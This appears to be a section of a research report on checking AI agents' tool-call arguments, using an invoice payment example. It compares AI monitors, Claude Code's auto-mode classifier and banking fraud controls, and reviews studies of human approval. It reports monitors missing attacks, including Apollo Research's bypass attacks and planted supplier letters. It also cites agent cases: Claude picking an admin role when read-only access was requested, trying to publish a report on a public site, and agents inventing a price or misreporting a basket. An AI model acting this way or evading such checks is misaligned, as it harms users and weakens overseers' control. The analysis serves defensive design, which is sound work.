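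Mou and colleagues built TS-Bench, which allows a broader comparison, by labelling each step in logs from existing agent tests. One of their four patterns of unsafe behaviour is calling an ordinary tool with risky arguments. They discuss this pattern mainly in relation to the AgentDojo logs, which contain 868 safe and 352 unsafe steps. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the accuracy and catch rates they report.

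| Monitor | Type | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | general | 100.0% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | general | 92.3% | 25.5% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | trained for agents | 97.2% | 53.8% |
| TS-Guard | trained for agents | 89.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | trained for chat | 21.9% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | trained for chat | 1.7% | 1.5% |

GPT-4o caught every unsafe step, but it also flagged most of the safe ones. Mou and colleagues found that an injection anywhere in the history led several monitors to flag harmless calls. TS-Guard avoided most of these false alarms, although it is based on an old 7B model and its training data didn't include AgentDojo. Training on labelled steps therefore seems to matter more than model size.

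TS-Guard's results, like Progent's, may not carry over to the invoice case, because attacks in AgentDojo often require a call the user never wanted.

### Finding the fault in a flagged run

A reviewer who receives a flag also needs to know what is wrong. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on 503 safe and 497 unsafe runs, which five reviewers had checked. GPT-5.4 caught 87.1% of the unsafe runs and flagged about 40% of the safe ones. It picked the correct main failure from 14 types for only 13.5% of the unsafe runs, compared with about 7% for random guessing. The best monitor on this question, a 4B model trained to diagnose agent runs, reached 16.5%.

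Each run had a single correct type, so some of the wrong answers may have described a real but secondary fault. But a reviewer who relies on the monitor's diagnosis will often look in the wrong place. An investigator should compare every important argument with its source, including those the monitor didn't mention.

### Detectors without a language model

A company can also train a small classifier on its own records of tool calls. Zavrak's detector works this way and needs no language model to classify a call. It turns the first 512 characters of a call's arguments into a list of 384 numbers that represent their general meaning. This helps explain why it did badly when only the arguments had been altered, since changing "4180" to "4810" in a sentence about an invoice barely changes the sentence's general meaning.

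Zavrak's simpler classifiers did surprisingly well on ATBench. One caught 61% of unsafe runs and flagged 21% of safe ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, in Li and colleagues' test, caught 74% and flagged about 23%. The classifier had the advantage of training on other ATBench runs. Zavrak also shows that a detector can score much higher when the test includes tasks from its training data. The version that saw little more than tool names scored 0.898 with those tasks in the test and 0.64 without them.

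Another approach is to examine the internal activity of the agent's model while it writes the call. In *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, Noël (2026) measured patterns of attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each piece of text influences the others. The method needs no labelled training data, only a threshold set on a small sample. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single measure caught 213 of the 217 faulty calls in a set of 1,000, but only 23.6% of its flags were correct, so it must have flagged about 900 calls. A more balanced version, tested on finance tasks, caught 86.1% of faulty calls with a false alarm rate of about 32%.

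Noël's three models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. The faults included invented function names and broken schemas as well as wrong values. Customers of a closed model can't read its attention patterns. The method would also do little to catch a false account number on a bill, because an agent that copies the number correctly has no reason to show signs of confusion.

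### A deployed classifier

Anthropic has published figures for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026. Claude Code first applies the user's fixed rules about which actions to deny and which need the user's approval. The classifier then checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. By default, it treats only the working folder and the code repository's configured remote copies as trusted, so a company has to list any other destinations it trusts.

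The table combines three sources. gu-log (2026), a blog, reports figures that Anthropic released in March. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds later tests. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test that used deliberately vague or broad requests.

| Test | Harmful actions missed | Sound actions blocked | Source |
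|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | | 0.4% | gu-log |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the request | 17% | | gu-log |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | | gu-log |
| 1,053 trials with clearly dangerous commands | 11% | | Anthropic |
| Attacks devised by Apollo Research | 7% | | Anthropic |
| 253 actions after vague or broad requests | 81.0% | 19.8% | BestHub |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant of Anthropic's own figures, because it comes from real actions that nobody had designed to be obvious. With only 52 examples, the actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier works in two stages, and in the March figures the second stage reduced false alarms but let more leaks through. Adding it cut the share of real calls blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% and raised the share of synthetic leaks missed from 1.8% to 5.7%.

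The stress test varied how clearly the user described the task, how many objects the request could affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode blocked 27 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority and 22 of 111 that didn't. Both rates are about one in five, so blocking had almost no relation to whether the user had authorised the action. Some of the missed actions may never have reached the classifier, because auto mode approves file edits in the working folder without running it. The test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has improved the classifier since its launch.

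One of those improvements came after Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found attacks that got through. Anthropic gave the classifier more facts, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Such facts help because the same command can be harmless or destructive depending on the situation. For example, `git reset --hard` is harmless in a clean repository but destroys unsaved work if there is any. On attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

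Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the classifier, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode.

### Why monitors miss wrong values

Many misses occur because the monitor has no reference value to compare the argument with. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on a monitor for long agent runs, describes a user who says an assembly line is too slow. The agent looks up the settings, finds a speed of 5 and raises it to 8. The monitor accepted this change, which the benchmark labels "unsafe". The run was short and every call was valid, but the run didn't include the machine's safe maximum. A more capable model might have asked about the limit, but it couldn't have known whether 8 was too fast.

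In other cases the history contains a reason to believe the wrong value. A letter announcing a supplier's new bank details makes a payment to the new account look careful rather than suspicious. The subject line in the Spotify example misled an AI guard this way. Showing the monitor more of the history can make this worse if the extra text comes from the attacker. Checking where the value came from can help, because that check doesn't depend on how convincing the text is.

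A monitor may also be given the right value and still miss a difference of a few characters. For example, it can confirm that the agent is paying the right supplier's March invoice without comparing the digits of the amounts. Having the monitor copy out the amounts from the call and the invoice, then comparing them with ordinary code, should prevent most such oversights. In the clean-up case, code should likewise resolve the paths before the monitor receives them.

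### Where no rule can be written

Monitors are most useful for arguments whose correct value depends on the purpose of the task. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an employee asked Claude for read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a cloud role that gave full administrative control of the account, and auto mode stopped the call because the role didn't match the request. The role's name was a valid value, and another employee might have needed that role. A fixed rule could have banned it for everyone, but specifying which role suits each possible request would take a great many rules.

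In a second case, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. A list of permitted sites would also have stopped the attempt, if someone had written the list and kept it up to date.

Rules are even less useful for checking free text. A shop's agent might promise a customer a refund the shop doesn't owe, in ordinary words with no links. A monitor that can see the order and the refund policy could recognise that the promise is wrong. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, from Mozilla.ai, notes that labelled examples for testing guardrails are harder to find for tool calls than for prompt injection. The shop would therefore have to collect its own examples of good and bad messages to know how often the monitor is right.

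## Checking payee and amount against an independent record

A monitor can't tell that an account number is wrong if everything it reads contains the same wrong number. Companies had this problem long before they used AI agents, because criminals often persuade staff to pay a genuine invoice into a changed account. Banks and accounts departments have developed several controls against this fraud, most of which compare the payment with a record the criminal probably couldn't access.

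### Invoice redirection

The fraud usually goes like this:

1. A criminal finds out about a genuine invoice, often by breaking into an e-mail account.
2. The criminal writes to the customer, posing as the supplier, and says that the supplier's bank details have changed.
3. The customer pays the right amount, for goods that did arrive, into the criminal's account.
4. The supplier asks where its money is, often after the criminal has moved it on.

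The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, puts UK losses from "invoice and mandate scams" at £41.3 million in 2025. The number of cases has halved since 2020, but businesses account for the smaller part of that fall.

| UK invoice and mandate scams | 2020 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, business accounts | 1,818 | 1,217 | −33% |
| Cases, personal accounts | 2,903 | 1,088 | −63% |
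| Losses, business accounts | £43.6m | £28.0m | −36% |
| Losses, personal accounts | £25.1m | £13.3m | −47% |

Businesses lost about £23,000 per case in 2025 and got back 38% of the money, compared with 71% for personal customers. UK Finance explains that businesses regularly make large genuine payments, so a fraudulent one is harder to spot. A fraudulent payment would also be harder to spot if an agent paid hundreds of invoices. The figures count only cases in which someone lost money, so they don't measure what share of attempts the controls stopped.

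American losses are far larger. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists $3 billion in losses from business e-mail compromise in 2025, second only to investment fraud. Most of that money was lost through wire transfers, according to CyberScoop. The category covers many kinds of fraud that use a hacked or imitated business e-mail account, so changed invoices account for only part of the losses.

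In another group of scams, the payee is dishonest from the start, as with a fake shop or investment fund. UK losses from these rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses from all scams in which victims authorised the payment rose by another 22% in the first half of 2026. Checking the account does little against a fake shop, because the money goes to the account the payer meant to pay. Catching an agent's payment to such a shop would require a check on its choice of seller.

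### Comparing the name with the account

Traditionally, a bank transfer went to whatever account number the payer entered, and nobody compared the number with the payee's name. The UK introduced this check, called Confirmation of Payee, in 2020. The EU's version, Verification of Payee, became compulsory in the euro area in October 2025 under *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024).

The payer enters a name and an account number. As Mondaq's *New EU regulation making euro instant payments available has been published* describes, the payer's bank then asks the payee's bank whether the two belong together, before it asks the payer to authorise the payment. There are three main answers:

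| Answer | What the payer learns |
|---|---|
| Match | the name fits the account |
| Close match | the name is slightly different, and the bank shows the registered one |
| No match | the name doesn't fit the account |

The most detailed evaluation comes from the UK's Payment Systems Regulator. Its *Confirmation of Payee* (2022) explains the method, which compares the change in the number and value of relevant scams per million payments at banks that had introduced the check with the change at banks that hadn't. Its *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) gives the results for four periods, all starting in the third quarter of 2020.

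| End of period | Estimated effect on value of scams | Estimated effect on number of scams |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2021 | −10% | −35% |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 | −17% | −43% |
| First quarter of 2022 | −16% | −21% |
| Second quarter of 2022 | no discernible effect | no discernible effect |

In the first three periods the number of scams fell more than their value, which suggests that the check stopped small scams more often than large ones. The effect had disappeared by mid-2022. Several payment firms told the regulator that criminals were adapting, for example by persuading customers to go ahead despite the check.

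The method may also overstate how many scams the check prevented. If a criminal moves a scam from a bank with the check to one without it, the gap between the two groups widens although the check has prevented no scam. The regulator found signs of such movement. Firms without the check handled less than 5% of transactions on the UK's main instant payment network, but received 15% to 20% of the money lost to the relevant scams. The regulator concluded that closing this gap in coverage would probably prevent more fraud than its estimates implied. Even so, it could quantify benefits of only £8.5 million to £21 million a year from extending the check to about 400 more firms, against costs of about £20 million.

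The evidence is somewhat better for honest mistakes. In the first full year of the check at the six largest banking groups, the value of payments accidentally sent to the wrong account fell by 35% relative to all payments, and their number fell by 28%. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. The result is still encouraging for checking agents' payments, since agents can also mistype or misread an account number.

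Other measures also make it hard to credit the name check with the long decline in UK invoice fraud. Since October 2024, the UK has required banks to reimburse many scam victims. In its *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), Frontier Economics found that the monthly value of scams in the following year was about 21% lower than in 2023, and it considers the rule a key reason. Most of the fall in invoice fraud came before that rule, but banks were also adding warnings and improving fraud detection during those years.

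The available EU figures mostly measure use. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, counted 57.4 million verifications in the first five months of its service, and the Association of Corporate Treasurers' *Update on the Payments landscape* (2026) reports almost 3,000 participating payment firms. Neither figure measures how much fraud the check has stopped.

### How wrong payments get past a name check

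A name check will pass a criminal's account if it is in a matching name. A criminal might open an account with a stolen identity, or register a company whose name is almost the same as the supplier's. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) reports nearly 130,000 UK identity fraud cases in the first half of 2026, 68% of them aimed at bank accounts or payment cards. These figures show that criminals often try to get accounts in other people's names, though not how many of the accounts imitated a supplier.

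Payers can also ignore the warning. Finance Finland's *Online credit transfers will change on 9 October* tells customers that they may continue after a mismatch but then accept full responsibility for the payment. A criminal can prepare the payer for the warning by writing that the new account belongs to a parent company, so the bank may show one.

Correct payments can also trigger warnings. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* lists several reasons: companies trade under more than one name, payment systems cut off long names, and some firms collect money through an account in another firm's name. Suppose that one correct payment in 50 triggers a warning and one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent. Even if the check catches every fraud, staff will see about 200 false warnings for each fraudulent payment. Storing each supplier's registered name instead of its trading name would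 prevent some of these false warnings.

Companies may get no warning. In a legal briefing, Siebrecht notes that payers who aren't consumers can waive the EU check. When the UK regulator consulted on its own rules, one respondent wanted them to cover files containing many payments, because customers were reporting significant fraud through such files. A company that lets an agent pay invoices in batches should find out whether its bank checks each name.

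### Binding the approval to the amount and payee

Another control protects a payment between the moment someone approves it and the moment the bank carries it out. Article 5 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 requires the payer's bank to show the amount and the payee, and to tie the authentication code to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. One way to do this is to calculate the code from the payment details and a secret key:

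```
code = f(secret_key, amount, payee_account)

approved payment: f(key, 4180.00, supplier_account) = 731904
changed payment:  f(key, 4810.00, supplier_account) = 265518
```

The bank receives the code 731904 with a payment of €4,810, calculates 265518 for that payment, and rejects it because the codes differ. This check catches a tool that alters a payment after approval. For a batch, however, the regulation ties the code only to the total and the payees, so the code can still match if the tool moves €630 from one supplier in the batch to another.

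The code doesn't show that the approved values were right. The European Central Bank and European Banking Authority's *Joint report on payment fraud* (2025) found that customers bore about 85% of losses from credit transfer fraud in 2024, mainly because scammers had tricked them into making the payment. When that happens, the code is valid but tied to the criminal's account. The control is also much less useful if an agent can receive and enter the code without anyone else seeing the payment.

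### Calling the supplier

When a message announces new bank details, an employee can phone the supplier and ask whether the change is real. The consumer organisation Which? similarly advises the public to verify claims through trusted contact details. The phone number has to come from a record older than the message, since a false message may include a false number. Replying to the e-mail is also unreliable, because the criminal may control the supplier's mailbox.

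Nobody seems to have published a catch rate for such calls. The calls should stop most redirections if staff make them, because the criminal would have to intercept the supplier's phone calls as well as its e-mail. The check is more likely to fail because a busy employee skips the call or dials the number in the letter. Software can reduce that risk by displaying the old number and keeping the new account inactive until an employee records the result of the call.

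A call-back covers only announced changes. If an agent misreads a digit in an account number that hasn't changed, nothing prompts a call unless the payment system treats every unfamiliar account as a change.

### Splitting preparation and release

Under dual control, one person prepares a payment and another releases it. This makes it harder for a single employee to steal and gives the company a second chance to notice a mistake, but how well it works depends on what the second person checks.

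Suppose each person misses one wrong account in five. If their errors are independent, both will miss one in 25:

```
0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04
```

If two people checking a payment rely on the same false letter, the second will miss nearly everything the first missed, and the combined miss rate will stay close to one in five. Two copies of the same model reading the same invoice are probably closer to this case than to two independent checks. The person or system that releases the payment should therefore get the account from the supplier file and the amount from the order before reading the preparer's summary.

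### Matching the invoice to the order and delivery

None of the name checks looks at the amount. Accounts departments have a separate control for this, called three-way matching, which compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. For the March invoice, leaving out tax, the records might be:

| Record | Who creates it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | buyer | 220 boxes of paper at €19.00 |
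| Delivery record | warehouse | 220 boxes received |
| Invoice | supplier | 220 boxes, €4,180.00 |

Software can calculate what the company owes without using the invoice total:

```
payable = min(boxes_ordered, boxes_received) * order_price
ok = already_paid + payment <= payable + tolerance
```

The tolerance allows for small differences such as rounding. With a tolerance of €50, the check allows at most €4,230, so it stops a payment of €4,810. It also stops a second payment of €4,180 for the same order. If only 200 boxes had arrived, the company would owe €3,800, and the check would stop a payment of €4,180 even though the agent had copied the invoice correctly. A payment of €418 would pass, so a company that wants to catch underpayments also needs a minimum.

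Matching works only if the three records exist and different people create them. Rent and legal advice have no delivery record, so the company has to compare those bills with a contract or an agreed budget. If one agent can place the order, record the delivery and pay the bill, a single misunderstanding can put the same wrong number in every record.

### The March invoice under each control

The table shows what each control does with the two wrong payments, assuming that the agent made the error before anyone approved the payment.

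| Control | €4,180 to a stranger's account | €4,810 to the supplier's account |
|---|---|---|
| Name check | warns, unless the account is in a matching name | passes |
| Code tied to amount and payee | passes | passes |
| Call to a known number | stops it if the company treats the account as a change | doesn't apply |
| Second person releases | stops it if they check the supplier file | stops it if they check the order |
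| Matching to order and delivery | passes | stops it |

Matching lets the first payment through because the company ordered the paper, received it and owes €4,180. A perfect match may even reassure whoever approves the payment. The company therefore needs at least one control for the account and another for the amount. The code is still worth having because it is the only one of the five designed to catch a change made after approval.

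### Keeping the record independent of the agent

These controls also work for agents, but only if neither the agent nor the material it read could have altered the second source. For each record a check uses, the developer should list everyone and everything that can write to it, including the agent.

The supplier file is often not an independent record. If the same agent handles suppliers' letters and pays their invoices, a criminal can send it a false letter about new bank details. The agent updates the file and pays the invoice a week later, and the payment matches the file because both use the criminal's account details. Kekatos and colleagues used planted lines to fool a simple known-payee check in much the same way. It is safer to give the agent read-only access to the file and have an employee confirm by phone any changes it proposes. The company can also hold the first payment to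 any new account for a few days, which gives the real supplier time to object if it receives a notice of the change at its old address.

A name check needs the same care, because the payer supplies both the name and the account number. Suppose the false invoice comes from "Northfield Paper Services", and the criminal has an account in that name. If the agent copies both the name and the account number from the invoice, the bank will report a match. The payment software should instead take the name from the supplier file, so the bank compares the name on the criminal's account with "Northfield Paper".

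When the payee name is a close match, the bank responds with the registered name, and an agent that treats this as an ordinary error may enter that name and try again. The second check will then return a match, although nobody has established that the two names belong to the same company. The software should keep the first result, block retries with a new name, and pass the payment to someone who can check the supplier's registration or call the supplier.

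Refunds are easier, since the customer usually can't edit the shop's order totals or the warehouse's list of returned items.

Deletions are harder to check because a folder rarely has records comparable to an order and a delivery record. The developer can create one by having the software that makes temporary files write each path to a log that the agent can't change. The deletion tool then removes only files in that log. A command that named the finished reports' folder would leave the reports in place, because the temporary-file software never created them. Temporary files missing from the log would also remain, so someone would have to delete them by hand.

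## Asking a person to approve the call

Several controls on invoices depend on an employee who releases a payment, phones a supplier or decides what to do about a mismatch. Agent products similarly rely on a person when they pause a call until someone approves it. That person may know things that aren't in any record, such as that the owner wants to give a loyal customer a full refund. But they also have to notice when a value is wrong, and experiments with bank transfers show that people often don't.

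### The steps of an approval

Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang (2010), in *Display Security for Online Transactions*, describe how customers approve a bank transfer by text message. The customer enters the transfer on a computer, and the bank texts back the details it received, along with a one-time code. The customer is supposed to compare those details with the intended transfer and enter the code only if they agree. Approving an agent's call works in much the same way, except that the agent fills in the values:

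1. The agent writes the call, and the software pauses it.
2. The software displays some or all of the values.
3. The person compares them with what they should be.
4. The person approves or refuses.
5. The software runs the approved call.

Any step after the first can fail, even if the others work.

| Step | A failure in the invoice case |
|---|---|
| Display | the prompt names the supplier but leaves out the account number |
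| Comparison | the person doesn't look at the order, or reads €4,810 as €4,180 |
| Answer | the person clicks "don't ask again" and so approves later payments too |
| Execution | a tool changes the amount after the approval |

A convenient display can encourage people to skip the comparison. Haupert's doctoral thesis, *Sicherheit mobiler Bankgeschäfte zwischen Innovation und Regulierung* (2019), describes an Apple feature that offers to copy a bank's code from a text message into the payment page. The suggestion shows the amount but not the recipient, so a customer can approve a transfer to the wrong account without opening the message.

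### When the screen shows a different transaction

A careful person can still approve the wrong call if the display is false. *PhotoTAN banking on mobile devices is not secure* (2016), a news release from the German university FAU, describes a demonstration in which Haupert and his colleague Tilo Müller manipulated the approval apps of three German banks on a smartphone. The screen showed a transfer of ten cents to the tax office while the bank carried out a transfer of €13 to a private account. The user could not see the real transfer because the same phone both started and confirmed it.

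In February 2025, thieves used a false display on a far larger scale to steal about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Several authorised people had to approve any transfer from the wallet. The thieves had altered the wallet software's web page so that it showed a routine transfer, while the transaction the approvers were actually signing gave the thieves control of the wallet. Requiring more approvers would have helped little if they had all relied on that page.

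An agent that can control a computer creates a similar risk if the approval prompt appears on that computer. The agent, or hostile software it has installed, might change the text of the prompt or click the approve button. It is safer to show the prompt on a device the agent can't reach and to fill it with values taken directly from the call.

### Experiments with altered transfers

*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) reports the earliest of these experiments on checking account numbers. People made transfers on a simulated bank website and received text messages in which the account number was sometimes wrong. The attacks succeeded 21% of the time when half the digits had changed, and 61% of the time when only one digit out of eight had changed.

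*Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs* (Alhanahnah and Chadwick, 2016) reports two similar experiments on whether people notice more changes to a transfer when a device reads it aloud as well as displaying it. In the first, ten students made five transfers with a display alone and then five with a display and speech. In each set, the simulated bank changed one digit of one account number. The second recruited people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and the changes ranged from one digit to the whole account number.

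*Betrugsschutz beim Online-Banking* (Paulisch, Schmuntzsch and Rötting, 2017) tested people at the Technical University of Berlin with two approval methods used by German banks. In one scenario, the transfer details changed in the background after the customer had entered them.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlZomai and colleagues | 92 in total | half the account digits | 21% |
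| AlZomai and colleagues | 92 in total | one account digit | 61% |
| Alhanahnah and Chadwick, display | 10 students | one account digit | 70% |
| Alhanahnah and Chadwick, display and speech | the same 10 | one account digit | 40% |
| Alhanahnah and Chadwick, display | 192 online | one or more account digits | 88% |
| Alhanahnah and Chadwick, display and speech | 221 online | one or more account digits | 67% |
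| Paulisch and colleagues | not stated | transfer details | 71%, including people who noticed too late |

The student results agree with the 2008 experiment on single digits, but ten people are too few to give a precise rate. Practice may also explain part of the improvement with speech, because every student used the speech device second. The online experiment avoided this by giving each person only one device, but its miss rates are probably too high. Alhanahnah and Chadwick discarded 82% of the submissions and suspect that many of the remaining participants approved everything just to get paid.

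For account numbers, the 21% figure is more relevant to fraud than the 61% figure. A thief is very unlikely to control an account whose number differs from the supplier's by one digit, and a European account number with a single altered digit would fail its check-digit test anyway. Amounts have no check digits, so this test can't catch an altered amount. In the Berlin scenario, 65% of people didn't compare the account number and 70% didn't check the amount, so most of them would presumably have approved a payment of €4,810.

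Changes seem harder to notice when a person is busy doing something else. In a preliminary test of a security system called IntegriScreen, simulated malware altered what people entered into a payment form. The only type of attack that fooled more than one participant changed three characters of the account number while the person was still copying it from a sheet of paper (*IntegriScreen*, 2020).

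In most of these experiments, people had just entered the transfer themselves, so they knew the correct details. Someone who approves an agent's payment may never have seen the account number before. Alhanahnah and Chadwick also altered one transfer in every five, whereas a real approver might see thousands of correct payments for each wrong one. Both differences suggest that people would miss more wrong payments when approving an agent's work. But the participants weren't risking their own money, and someone about to pay a large invoice with theirs may look more carefully.

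### Checking against the wrong source

People can compare two numbers correctly and still miss the error. Haupert noticed that many German banks repeat the transfer details on the web page where the customer enters the approval code. If malware has changed the account number on the computer, both that page and the customer's approval device show the wrong number. A customer who compares only those two will see a match and won't notice that the number differs from the one on the invoice.

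Haupert tested this attack on 100 online banking users and found it effective. He left the amount unchanged because customers usually know how much they owe but not the recipient's account number. Many participants didn't understand which comparison mattered for security, so they made the wrong one or none. He considers the banks partly responsible, since their pages suggest that the repeated details are trustworthy.

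An agent's approval prompt can mislead the person reading it. Suppose the prompt shows an account number beside a picture of the invoice it came from. The person sees that they match and approves the payment, but the invoice is false. To prevent this, the prompt should show the account number from the supplier file, and the software should fetch that number without going through the agent.

### People reviewing an agent's work

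*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in what an agent has done. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, a research tool in which an agent browses the web and the user can read a list of its steps, look at screenshots and take over.

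In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. One of nine completed attempts to order a pizza ended with the wrong result, as did five of ten attempts to list recipes. The hardest task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts were wrong. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the correct answer.

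The child's price resembles a harmful argument because one invented number made the result wrong, though the other steps looked sensible. Participants found the list of steps long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. Reading the list didn't always help either. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the basket, but the basket held only two.

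The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with claims linked to screenshots, and a "specification" listing the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

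For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made a new display that combined the specification with the full list of steps. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption showed the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| Result | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
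| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The counts in the second and third rows were calculated from the published averages. By these counts, participants recognised no more errors in total with the new display, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from accepting correct answers. They recognised errors about 40 seconds faster, although with so few participants this could be chance. They were also more confident when they missed an error, which is worrying for an approval prompt because a confident person has less reason to look again.

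The marks beside the requirements may have added to this confidence. The researchers added them by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly reported as met received a green tick. A prompt for the invoice would have the same fault if it showed "amount checked" only because the agent reported checking it.

These participants had about five minutes to review each finished answer and could use the web freely. Someone approving a single payment has fewer values to check but usually takes far less time, so the 54% recognition rate doesn't directly apply.

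### Why a high approval rate proves little

Coding agents often ask for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code by default asks before it runs commands or changes files, and that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Anthropic later reported that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work.

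Either careful or careless users could produce the 97% approval rate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 calls are harmful and a user refuses 30, approving 97%. A careful user might refuse all 10 harmful calls and 20 harmless ones that they want done differently. A careless user who refuses 30 at random would stop, on average, only 3% of the harmful calls. People can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the comparison with plans doesn't show whether users are careless.

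To learn whether people check the calls they approve, researchers have to insert harmful ones and count how many people refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

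The testers refused the command in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after more than 50 prompts. Fatigue probably explains some of this decline, but some may come from differences between testers, because people who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner. The testers also had less at stake than developers working on their own code. Even so, people who miss obvious dangers this often probably would not notice one wrong digit.

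People refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode's classifier missed in the same test, so also having a person check every command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person's check may help more when a request is vague, because the user knows what they meant. The classifier did badly on such requests in the outside stress test, but that test didn't measure what people would have caught.

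Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode themselves and may have used the two modes for different work.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

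### How much checking a person can do

Suppose an employee approves 400 calls a day and spends 10 seconds on each:

```
400 × 10 seconds = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes
```

In ten seconds, the employee can read a name and an amount, but hardly has time to open the purchase order and check them against it. At one minute per call, the same employee would need 6 hours and 40 minutes, most of a working day.

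How often the employee stops a harmful call depends partly on the base rate. If 3 in 10,000 calls are harmful, the employee will see one about every eight working days. With a catch rate of 13.6%, they would stop one about every 61 working days, after spending roughly 68 hours approving calls. The catch rate could be higher for payments than for shell commands, but even if it were three times as high, stopping each harmful call would take a lot of the employee's time.

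If rules and monitors handled most calls and left only 20 a day for the employee, the same 67 minutes would allow 200 seconds for each. The employee would then have time to look up the order or phone the supplier. This works only if the 20 include most of the harmful calls, so the rules have to select potentially damaging calls as well as unusual ones. Payments to new accounts, deletions without a backup and refunds above the order total would be good candidates for review.

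When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks a call, Claude usually looks for another approach or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when a change to a live system could do serious damage.

### What the prompt should show

A prompt should display the few authority-bearing values and the amount, and state where each came from. For the wrong invoice amount, it might look like this:

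```
Pay Northfield Paper

Account   DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00
          Same as supplier file, last changed in 2023

Amount    €4,810.00
          DIFFERENT: purchase order says €4,180.00

[Refuse]   [Correct the amount]   [Approve the difference]
```

Ordinary code should look up the records and make both comparisons. If a difference is never acceptable, a rule can stop the payment without asking anyone. Asking a person is useful when there may be a good reason for the difference, such as an agreed delivery charge. The middle button is there because participants in the Magentic-UI studies asked for a way to suggest an alternative, instead of only accepting or rejecting the agent's action.

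The evidence for this layout is indirect. People recognised the most errors with the specification, which drew attention to requirements and assumptions, but that result comes from a small study with unmatched tasks. The redesigned display in the controlled study included the same information, and people didn't recognise more errors with it. An important difference in the example above is that the software finds the discrepancy, so the person only has to decide whether it is acceptable.

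Highlighting without such a comparison may do little. Web browsers show the main part of a site's address in bold so that people can spot a fake. The eye-tracking paper *Tracking users’ fixations when evaluating the validity of a web site* notes that its researchers had earlier found little evidence that this works, even when they told people where to look. Participants in the Berlin tests asked for the parts of long account numbers to stand out more clearly, but that doesn't show the change would help them catch errors. A sentence such as "We have never paid this account" can also tell a person that the number is new, which bold digits can't do.

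Alzomai and colleagues proposed a system that makes the comparison instead of the customer. A phone photographs the transfer on the computer screen, converts the picture to text and compares it with the bank's message. The conversion worked in 49 of 60 attempts with a 2010 phone. Agent software doesn't need a photograph, because the call and the company's records are already digital.

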